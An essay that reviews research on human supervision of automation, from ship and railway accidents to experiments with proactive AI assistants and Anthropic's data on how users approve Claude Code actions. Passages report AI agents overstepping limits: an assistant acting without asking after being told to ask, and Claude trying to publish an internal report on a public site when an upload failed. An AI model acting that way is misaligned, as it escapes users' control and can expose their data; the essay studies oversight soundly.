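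At Milford Haven, someone had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. With so many failings together, we cannot tell how much difference fewer alarms would have made. Still, the case shows that adding warnings can make a warning system worse. An office worker who uses several AI assistants could have this problem on a small scale, because each program's designers see only their own notices, while the worker gets all of them.

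### A takeover that made the turn worse

The officers of the cruise ship Crown Princess knew something was wrong with the steering. The ship, which had been in service for about a month, left Port Canaveral, Florida, on 18 July 2006 with 4,545 people on board. About an hour later the crew switched on the automatic steering, part of a navigation system from the same product family as the Royal Majesty's.

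The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) uses the ship's data recorder to reconstruct what followed. Within two minutes the captain noticed that the heading was wandering. An alarm sounded because the rudder had reached the 5-degree limit set for the automatic steering. The remedies in the operating manual were to raise the limit, wait, or steer by hand. The staff captain, second in command, raised the limit to 10 degrees. The ship was travelling at about 19 knots in fairly shallow water, with about 26 feet beneath the keel.

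The steering had still not settled when the crew entered a new course and the ship began a long turn to port. At 15:18 the captain handed control to the second officer. Four minutes later the ship approached its new heading and started to wander again. The captain and staff captain left the bridge at about the same time.

The second officer thought the ship was turning too fast. He switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel, but turned it to port, further into the turn, and then back and forth several times. The ship leaned over by as much as 24 degrees. People fell or were struck by loose objects, and 298 passengers and crew were injured, 14 of them seriously.

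The swings resemble those of Bainbridge's inexperienced operator, but the accident is poor evidence that automation erodes skill. The automatic steering had been on for less than half an hour, and the investigators did not trace the officer's mistakes to years of disuse. They named his wheel commands as the probable cause. The contributing factors included his seniors' unsuitable settings, their departure before the heading was steady, and inadequate training in the navigation system.

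The accident is better evidence about the moment of takeover. When the second officer took over, the ship was already turning, and two more senior people had failed to resolve about 15 minutes of steering trouble. Taking the wheel was reasonable, and the manual listed it as a remedy. Nobody can know whether the automatic steering would have settled if he had left it alone.

Manual control is only as safe as the situation the person takes over, though designers often treat it as the safe state to return to. If a worker stops a calendar assistant after it has moved three of six meetings, the new times may clash with the old ones. A stop button would be more useful if it also listed what had changed and what remained, or let the assistant finish a step that it could not safely leave half done.

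### Accidents without a count of safe journeys

The four accidents show that these failures happen to trained people with real responsibilities, but not whether automation makes accidents more or less common, because investigators rarely look at journeys on which nothing went wrong. Royal Majesty's crew had normally steered by the GPS receiver during the ship's three years in service. The accident report doesn't compare the accidents this may have prevented with the one it helped to cause.

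To measure the effect of automation on risk, a researcher would need four figures:

*relative risk = (accidents with automation ÷ hours with automation) ÷ (accidents without ÷ hours without)*

Suppose that automatic steering was on in 90 out of 100 groundings, and that ships use it for 95% of their hours at sea. The relative risk is then (90 ÷ 95) ÷ (10 ÷ 5), or about 0.47, so an hour with automatic steering would carry less than half the risk of an hour without it. Accident reports alone could make automatic steering look dangerous, because they show how many groundings happened with it on or off but not how many hours ships use it. Even the comparison by hours could mislead, since crews may choose to steer by hand in the most dangerous waters.

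The Cambrian system had been in full use for about six and a half years, with at least ten restarts a year, so the one known loss of speed limits came after more than 60 restarts. That is rare by office standards but very common for railway signalling, where the designers were aiming for less than one dangerous failure in hundreds of millions of hours. The true rate could be higher than one in 60, because the fault was hidden until a driver reported a problem.

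Investigators also judge people's actions knowing the outcome. Anyone who reads about Royal Majesty's last two hours knows that the ship is about to ground, so the yellow light, the red lights and the pale water all look like warnings. The second officer received these reports one at a time, while every display that he trusted showed the ship on course. A fair test of his conduct is whether it would have been wrong even if the ship had been on course. By that test, he was wrong to report a buoy that he hadn't seen, but he may not have been wrong to take no action over a single yellow light.

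The same test helps in assessing the charge that the crew relied too much on the system. A single failure is weak evidence of how much checking a system needs. In this case the charge is fairly well supported even without hindsight, because the crew knew that the satellite signal sometimes failed and had a second receiver to compare it with.

Accident evidence can be incomplete or contradictory. On the Cambrian lines, staff deleted the database and lost the event logs while trying to get trains running again. RAIB could therefore call database corruption only the probable cause, even after the supplier had rebuilt the system in a laboratory. On Royal Majesty, the chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the GPS error at the grounding some five hours later, which was at least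 15 miles and had been building up since the previous day.

### Signallers on ordinary afternoons

Researchers can learn about uneventful days by observing people at work. In addition to the simulator experiment with six signallers, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) reports observations and interviews at the signallers' own desks. These cover the same software, ARS, which British signalling centres have used since the late 1980s.

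An observer sat with 21 signallers at four centres. Each signaller had at least five years' experience with ARS, and three took part twice, making 24 sessions in all. Each session ran from 16:30 to 18:00, and every five seconds the observer noted what the signaller was doing. Most sessions were free of problems, and only three involved more than minor ones.

| Activity | Average share of the time | Lowest and highest |
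|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16% to 73% |
| Nothing to do with signalling, such as chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4% to 66% |
| Planning, for instance with the timetable | 11% | 3% to 23% |
| Intervening, for instance by setting a route | 9% | 1% to 19% |
| Talking to others about the traffic | 8% | 0.4% to 21% |

Signallers at the same desk, at the same time of day and with almost the same trains, differed greatly in how much they watched and how often they stepped in. One chose not to use ARS at all. These differences may not reflect fixed personal styles, because one signaller who took part twice at the same desk, on two days without trouble, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

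These signallers still seemed to be paying attention. None left the desk for as long as three minutes. They often sat back while they watched, but some then leaned forward and intervened, so they must have been taking in some information. Posture again could not show how much. Nobody judged whether the interventions were a good idea, so a signaller who intervened often might have been preventing delays or causing them.

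Each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS after their first session. On average, they were neutral about "I trust ARS". They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but they thought poorly of it during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet nearly all left it switched on. Signallers can let ARS run and overrule it in particular places, whereas the operators of the simulated pasteuriser chose between automatic and manual control. People may therefore use automation heavily without trusting it much, provided they can correct it with little effort.

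The researchers then compared the eight signallers who had intervened least, relative to others at the same desk, with the five who had intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was, although laboratory studies have usually found that competence and reliability matter most for trust.

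The data are too thin to show that understanding matters more than competence in real workplaces. Everyone agreed that ARS was competent on a normal day, so that statement could not distinguish one group from another. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. Of these 57 comparisons, nine were significant, when about three would be expected to be significant by chance. There is probably a real pattern, but any single result in it could be due to chance.

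The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may see less need to interfere. Signallers at desks where ARS makes more odd decisions may intervene more and feel that they understand it less, although the comparison within each desk makes this less likely. Some people may prefer to be in control and rate any automation harshly. The questionnaire also recorded only how well signallers thought they understood ARS, and nobody tested their actual understanding.

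In interviews, signallers pointed to poor planning data and bad decisions during disruption. Balfe concluded that ARS was hard to understand and predict because it gave signallers too little feedback, and that they had limited ways to direct it. ARS did not show which route it would set next, so a signaller who suspected it would choose badly had to either step in early, perhaps needlessly, or sit forward with a hand on the trackball and wait for the right moment.

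This arrangement wastes the attention of the most careful people. If ARS displayed its next few routes, signallers could overrule the bad ones without guessing. Researchers could test whether better understanding leads people to interfere less by giving that display to half of the signallers at each centre and comparing their interventions, and the resulting delays, with those of the other half.

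## Experiments with AI assistants that help without being asked

Signallers have to guess when to correct ARS, whereas the designers of an assistant that volunteers help have to time its messages around what the user is doing. Researchers first studied this timing problem with cockpit software, and have since tested AI assistants for programming, games, quizzes and office work.

### Software that interrupts

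In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller reported an experiment that varied how politely software gave advice separately from how accurate the advice was. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while software monitored the engines and suggested the likely cause of any fault. With good "etiquette", the software gave notice before it advised and waited for people to finish the check they were making. With bad etiquette, it interrupted without notice and urged them on to the next check. The advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

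People diagnosed more faults correctly when the software was more reliable. They also did better when the software had good etiquette, at both levels of reliability. The two effects were about the same size, so people did roughly as well with polite software that was right 60% of the time as with rude software that was right 80%. Wickens and Dixon's estimate that an aid needs to be about 70% reliable to be worth having may therefore depend partly on when the aid gives its advice.

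The rude version both interrupted people and rushed them, so the experiment does not show which did the harm. The polite version may have helped simply by leaving people time to check the advice. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), which describes a later experiment with the same two levels of reliability, notes that the benefits of good etiquette had appeared especially with software with a human-like persona.

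### Suggestions for programmers

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI programming assistant on 65 students. Each student wrote code for 20 minutes with a chat assistant that answered only when asked, and for 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unprompted.

The basic version waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or message. It then showed three suggestions as one-line summaries that the student could expand. If a program failed when the student ran it, the suggestions appeared immediately. Another version added a button that previewed a suggestion inside the student's own code. The "persistent" version cut the 20-second wait to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time and left out some of the instructions that guided the model.

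| Version | Gain in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were statistically significant. The persistent version helped students about as much as the version with a preview, but fewer than half preferred it to ordinary chat, and some called it "distracting" and "annoying". Its users opened more suggestions than users of the basic version (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences could be due to chance. The persistent version differed from the basic one in three ways, so timing may not fully explain its unpopularity.

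The gains can't all be credited to initiative, because the unprompted assistants could also read the student's code, while the ordinary chat assistant saw only what the student pasted into it. Some students said they liked this extra context. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant that can read the code but waits for a question.

One result suggests that unprompted help can make people more careful. When building a larger program, a third of the students who received unprompted suggestions wrote tests for their code, compared with 13.3% of those who used ordinary chat. The instructions had asked everyone to write tests, so the suggestions may have served as a reminder. But when students explained which assistant they preferred, they mentioned the relevance of suggestions but never their correctness, even though a tutorial had warned them to check.

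### Choosing the moment

An assistant that commented even more often did worse. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) studied ten people with computing degrees as they played a puzzle game about programs that run several processes at once. A helper called PEARL commented whenever players made a new link on the board, with no minimum gap between messages. Players could turn the comments off. On another level, they used a display of other players' solutions, which offered no comments.

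At least five of the ten players minimised or abandoned PEARL. Four objected to the interruptions, and one of them said that feedback came after every change, even halfway through a set of changes. Another player received a message about a piece they had already removed. Average frustration was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the display. Three players found the advice generic. But several of those who disliked the interruptions valued the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it.

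Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tried to detect when a person needs help. They gave 32 people multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and recorded their mouse movements and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. When software classified someone as struggling based on these signals, it offered an explanation from a language model.

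After each question, the well-timed version became more likely to offer help if the person had answered wrongly without being offered any, and less likely if they had refused help and answered correctly. A deliberately mistimed version made the opposite adjustments, and a control version made random ones. Each participant used all three versions.

With the well-timed version, people answered 62% of questions correctly and accepted 68% of the offers. The figures were 51% and 39% with the mistimed version, and 55% and 44% with the random one. The kind of help was the same in all three, so its timing does seem to matter. However, people also accepted more explanations with the well-timed version, about ten per 20 questions compared with six or seven in the others, and some of the improvement may come from this extra help. The software also had feedback after each question on whether the answer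 was right, which an office assistant usually would not have.

Even the well-timed version matched people's own view of whether they needed help only 61% of the time. Still, 30 of the 32 participants did not find the offers disruptive. Badly timed offers may be less disruptive in a quiz than in PEARL's game, because each question is a separate small task and an offer doesn't interrupt a longer plan.

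Some participants began to rely on the offers. One relaxed during a block of questions because they knew help would come. Another said of a later block, in which offers became rarer, "I kept waiting for it". In the Berlin experiments, people who had never seen their aid miss a fault tended to assume that nothing was wrong when it gave no warning. These quiz takers knew they needed help, but they also relied on the software for when to get it. The evidence comes from interviews after about 15 to 18 minutes with each version, so it doesn't show how common the habit is or whether it would last.

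### Offering help and providing it

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether people feel a difference between an assistant that asks "would you like me to do this?" and one that just does it. They measured "self-threat", the feeling that being helped damages one's positive self-image, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

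In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States each read a short scene in which they were preparing a presentation for a client. Either ChatGPT or a colleague helped them, with or without being asked. Average self-threat was 2.37 when the worker asked ChatGPT for help and 2.70 when ChatGPT helped unasked. With a colleague, the figures were 1.83 and 2.83. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either source, but whether the worker had asked made a much bigger difference when the helper was a colleague.

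The second experiment distinguished between offering help and providing it. Another 571 workers read about an AI add-on for presentation software that either responded to a request, offered to work on some ideas, or announced that it had already drafted the presentation.

| What happens in the scene | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker asks for help | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 |
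| The AI offers help | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 |
| The AI provides a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, whether or not the assistant asked first. The difference in threat between asking first and not asking could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

These effects are small. In the first experiment, the type of help explained less than 1% of the variation in self-threat when the helper was ChatGPT, and in the second it explained about 2%. People who felt more threatened were less willing to use the AI, but Harari and Amir measured both in the same questionnaire, so they can't show that one caused the other. Participants also read a scene and said what they would do, rather than receiving actual help.

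The AI that "provided" help only attached a draft, which the worker could ignore, and sent nothing to the client. In the calendar example, this is closer to preparing a new time for the supplier call than to moving the call. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would feel the same about an offer of help and a completed action that affects others.

People do seem to care whether an assistant asks before acting when they have told it to. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models to read 14 scenarios. In one, a user taking a language class tells an assistant to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant asks on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a session first and then reports it. The session is correct and doesn't conflict with anything.

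Participants rated their trust in such assistants on a five-point scale at three points in a simulated week. When an assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. When it went back to respecting them, trust rose by 1.27. In the sequence with a single lapse in the middle, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants were reminded of their earlier rating before giving a new one, which may have encouraged them to change it. They also spent only a few minutes reading, so the results can't show how long real distrust lasts.

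Ignoring the user's wishes could also mean asking too often. One participant lost trust in an assistant that kept requesting approval after the user had told it not to. But participants forgave unnecessary questions more readily than unauthorised actions. They had to choose between an assistant that did flawless work but ignored the user's wishes about approval, and one that respected those wishes but left something out. They chose the second assistant 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve each action, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told the assistant to go ahead without asking.

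The two studies are compatible because the workers in Harari and Amir's scenes had given the AI no instructions, so it broke no rule by producing a draft. An offer may do little to ease the discomfort of unrequested help, but asking first matters a great deal to people who have said they want to be asked.

### Help that arrives overnight

An assistant can also avoid interrupting by working while the user is away. Oh and colleagues asked the same 30 people about this in three scenarios. They accepted help in only 26.7% of responses when it was correct but would compete with the user's current task, but in 97.8% when it was prepared while the user slept, even if it would need correcting in the morning.

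These two figures come from different questions. The higher one is the share of responses in which participants said they would use flawed overnight work rather than start from scratch. When the researchers compared immediate and overnight help directly, acceptance rose by 67.7 percentage points, to about 94%.

That is still a very large difference, but immediate help had a clear drawback in the scenarios. In one, the user is finishing a job application due that evening. They have 10 points of AI allowance left, and the application needs 8. The assistant could use 6 points now to write a document for a later application, or write it overnight after the allowance renews. Writing it now would leave too few points for the application due that evening, so it is not surprising that people chose to wait.

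In a more balanced question, immediate help now took ten minutes to review, used nothing that the user needed and put no deadline at risk. People still chose overnight help in 64.4% of cases, which suggests that many value an unbroken stretch of work for its own sake. One person who preferred daytime help said they could not correct overnight work midway if it went in the wrong direction.

Participants also learned from the scenarios that the overnight work contained errors, and were willing to spend about 20 minutes on average fixing them. A real user who opens a finished document doesn't know whether it has errors or where they are. The participants' willingness to fix errors they were told about is therefore weak evidence that people would notice errors on their own.

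### How well models judge when to step in

Researchers have also built benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, to test unrequested help. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with apps such as messages, shopping and calendars. A language model plays the phone's owner and moves from screen to screen. The assistant under test watches and may propose an action, such as adding soap to a half-finished shopping list after a roommate texts that there is none left. It carries out the proposal only if the simulated owner accepts.

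The benchmark has 143 tasks, and each assistant attempted them four times. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed | Tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 17.5% |
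| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

GPT-5 made proposals more than twice as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet but completed fewer tasks. Many proposals came too early. The simulated owner responded to 15% to 23% of the four larger models' proposals by looking for more information before deciding. The owner did the same for about three-quarters of the proposals from Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone. This can happen when an assistant has read a whole email and suggests a meeting, but the owner has seen only the first line in a notification.

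Oh and colleagues built a benchmark of ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days. They tested 23 pairings of nine models with the software that connects a model to its tools. Part of the test measured timing by giving the assistant an urgent task and another that could wait. Claude Opus 5 handled these cases correctly 51.7% of the time, and every other model scored below 20%.

To score any points, an assistant had to choose the urgent task and also state that it was postponing the other one. In its better setup, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right task 74% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 27% of the time. The low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to announce a delay, which is a smaller fault than bad timing but still leaves users unable to tell a postponed task from an overlooked one.

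The benchmark also tested whether assistants asked first or acted alone, as the user preferred. Claude Opus 5 got this right 52.4% of the time and the other models between 39% and 51%. The models did better with simulated users who wanted to review actions than with those who wanted to delegate, because they were reluctant to act alone. The human participants forgave this kind of mistake more readily.

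The main tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Oh and colleagues switched it on for GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of its work rose from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100 at the highest setting. Its timing was best at the medium setting, and its judgement of when to ask hardly improved above the low setting. More reasoning therefore improved this model's work more than its decisions about when and how far to act. Developers have released newer models since both benchmarks appeared, so the scores may understate what assistants can now do.

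### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user lets researchers run the same week hundreds of times. But Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not reproduce fatigue, moods or the way people juggle several tasks, and that it ignores differences in how much people trust an assistant. Some real users would accept proposals without checking them, whereas the simulated user had instructions to be strict and reject anything vague. Its scrutiny also didn't decline over the day, so its acceptance rates can't predict how a tired person would respond to the thirtieth proposal.

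Language models' ratings of trust may also be unreliable. Oh and colleagues had two models rate how much a user would trust each assistant. On a five-point scale, the models gave Claude Opus 5 average scores of 4.72 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, although it had asked or acted as the user wished only about half the time. Human readers lowered their trust by almost two points after a single lapse of this kind. The people and the models rated different assistants, so the comparison is rough. But a developer who relied on such ratings could easily miss behaviour that drives users away.

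### Whether people catch the mistakes

Nearly all this research measures what people like, what they accept and how much they get done, and little of it measures whether they notice when the assistant is wrong. The 2004 flight experiment comes closest, because its software gave wrong advice at a known rate and the researchers counted correct diagnoses. Oh and colleagues showed participants some faulty answers next to correct ones, such as a recommendation for a monitor that could not connect to the user's laptop. Participants preferred the correct answer in 92.2% of comparisons. However, a real user usually gets a single answer and no hint that anything is wrong with it, whereas these participants could compare two, and the monitor scenario stated what the laptop could connect to. None of the studies with AI assistants did what the Berlin group did with its life-support system, which was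 to plant an error in the help people received during a task and record who caught it.

The programming study measured whether the work was correct, since faulty code would fail the tests. But students could have passed either by rejecting bad suggestions or by receiving good ones. A fairly small language model wrote the quiz explanations, and the results don't separate answers that followed a wrong explanation from the rest. PEARL's players took a knowledge test only once, after using both tools, so their scores can't show what each tool taught them. In the week-long scenarios about trust, the assistant's work was always correct.

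Mistakes in unrequested help may be harder to catch, because people who have not thought about the problem have nothing to compare the solution with. But people may also be more suspicious of help they didn't ask for. Researchers could test this by giving the same flawed draft to people who had requested it and people who had not, and counting how many in each group correct the flaw.

Until someone does this, high acceptance is an ambiguous result. Suppose an assistant makes 100 offers, 10 of which contain a mistake, and users can't tell the good offers from the bad ones. At the acceptance rates in the quiz experiment, they would accept about 35 good offers and 4 bad ones when the timing is poor, and about 61 good offers and 7 bad ones when the timing is good. Better timing is a clear improvement if a mistake takes a minute to fix, but it could be a loss if one bad offer can undo the benefit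 of ten good ones.

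## How people supervise AI agents in use

The AI company Anthropic has planted a mistake in approval prompts and counted who caught it, which the experiments with unrequested help did not do. It also has records of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in their daily work. Claude Code reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Some commands can do harm that never shows up in the finished code, such as deleting data or exposing a password, so until August 2026 the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had told it not to.

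Almost all of this evidence comes from programming, where people can check an agent's work by running it. A lawyer or an accountant may need as much expertise to check a document as to write it, so supervision could develop differently in their work.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using records of millions of interactions. A "turn" is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

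| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The first row could be a sign of complacency, since experienced users review fewer actions beforehand. Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a shift from approving each step, which new users do and so rarely need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

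That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people were paying less attention overall. Once users switch off the prompts, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting, whereas before they could reject it at the prompt. For example, a new user who rejected an action in 8% of turns and interrupted another 5% would step in more often than an experienced user who interrupted 9% and rejected nothing.

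Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns needed correcting. The records don't include that number, so we can't tell from them whether experienced users are complacent.

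The comparison may also reflect who becomes an experienced user. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered beginners towards approving each step.

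Less checking is reasonable if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with staff intervening less because the agent had improved, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. These questions help if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic does not claim to have shown that they do. Users who get used to them may also assume that all is well when the agent doesn't ask anything, as the Berlin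 volunteers did when their alarm was silent.

### Watching and waiting

In the records, a person who follows an agent's every step looks the same as one who isn't watching, until one of them interrupts it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The study started from an older model by Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale. In that model, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

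The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting, a stage the older model does not include. Some used the wait to plan work for another agent. One did other work or "just watch[ed] YouTube". Another would read the agent's output for a while, leave, and stop the agent if something looked wrong when they came back. The developers also put much of their effort into writing the plan, because it served as the agent's instructions. In online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, some developers said detailed plans let them leave agents alone for days.

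*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Few of the developers watched their agents closely, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning as it worked. They gave agents small tasks and checked the results, which was a sensible way to save effort as long as the tasks stayed small.

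*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 203 developers who used coding agents, conducted a year later, in August and September. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Habits may have changed as tasks grew longer, but people may also overstate how closely they watch.

The reasons developers most commonly gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly for work going in the wrong direction, so they may be less ready for a single harmful step in work that is otherwise going well.

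Supervising agents is also demanding. In the same survey, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave that rating to reviewing code they hadn't written. Bainbridge had warned that automation could leave people with the harder part of a job.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

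Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people read approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

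Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the figure describes people at work. The testers had no stake in the code, and no colleagues or customers would suffer if it was lost. Someone who knows they are using a test machine may reasonably approve a command that they would refuse on their own computer. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The lack of stakes seems likely to have had the larger effect, so developers working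 on their own projects probably catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much more.

Their skill also matters. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text of its article but as developers in a chart caption. Someone who can't read shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) can't reject a bad one for the right reason, however alert they are. More than half of the Berlin volunteers rejected a wrong diagnosis, but they had learned how to check diagnoses.

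The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. The testers who got that far may have clicked fastest from the beginning. Long sessions may also have involved tasks with more repetitive prompts. To separate fatigue from these differences, the vendor would have to give everyone a session of the same length and place the command early or late at random.

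Even real inattention isn't necessarily complacency, because most prompts are safe. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to read properly and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A person who reads them all spends about 28 hours for each dangerous command caught. That is too long if the command would have destroyed an afternoon's work, but worthwhile if it would have deleted a company's customer records, so a sensible user would read more slowly when a mistake could do more damage. The test used one kind of session for everyone, so it can't show whether people adjust in this way.

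Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of those surveyed, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types this way more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

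Hearing about incidents is very unlikely to make people careless. Those who use agents most may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey also relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and inattention was a problem. The researchers discarded 251 responses because the respondents had finished too quickly.

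Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the product that does the automated checking, and it published the test to explain why that check would replace most approval prompts by default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company also advertises that agents work longer without interruption under the new default, nine times longer according to its *Running auto mode in production*. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that people tire of confirming actions and that constant prompts won't keep them safe. He points out that the check missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about malicious attacks.

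The survey by Wu and colleagues, which is independent of the company, supports the general finding that many people approve actions without reading them closely, but it can't confirm the 13.6% figure.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

In everyday use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve action prompts by reflex.

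An approval rate of 97% does not show this by itself. If 3% of the actions were unwanted, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. The comparison with plans doesn't settle it either, because a plan contains many decisions and one bad one is enough to reject it. Suppose a plan has 16 parts, and the user objects to each with the same 3% probability as to a single action. The chance of rejecting the whole plan is then

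*1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39*

So people could reject 39% of plans without being more critical of each part than they are of single actions. Real plans vary in length and their parts are not independent, but the example shows that the difference between 3% and 39% is weak evidence that people judge plans more critically.

Rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary way to improve it. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues kept revising the plan with the agent until it was right. A user who sends back two drafts and accepts the third has rejected two-thirds of the plans but may still be happy with the agent.

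There are still good reasons to think people engage more with plans than with prompts for single actions. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, whereas a command may be a line of code with an obscure purpose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans also appear less often. If an agent presented fifty a day, people might start to approve them without scrutiny too.

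Many users have reduced the number of action prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the prompts users still saw. They had presumably silenced many of the most routine ones, so such a low rate among the rest is more worrying than the same rate across all actions would be.

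Users still need action prompts even when they have approved the plan carefully. Several of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. But an agent may depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A user could reasonably have approved a plan to share the report without considering that Claude might make it public.

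The finished code may not reveal such a step either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who compared the code before and after each change approved four of the riskier types of action less casually. Comparing versions gives them something specific to check, though the habit may also just be common among careful people.

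People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not compensate by using more safeguards than others. How much freedom an agent had depended far more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities explained about 2%. A single approval setting for all testing work, for example, will therefore suit some users badly.

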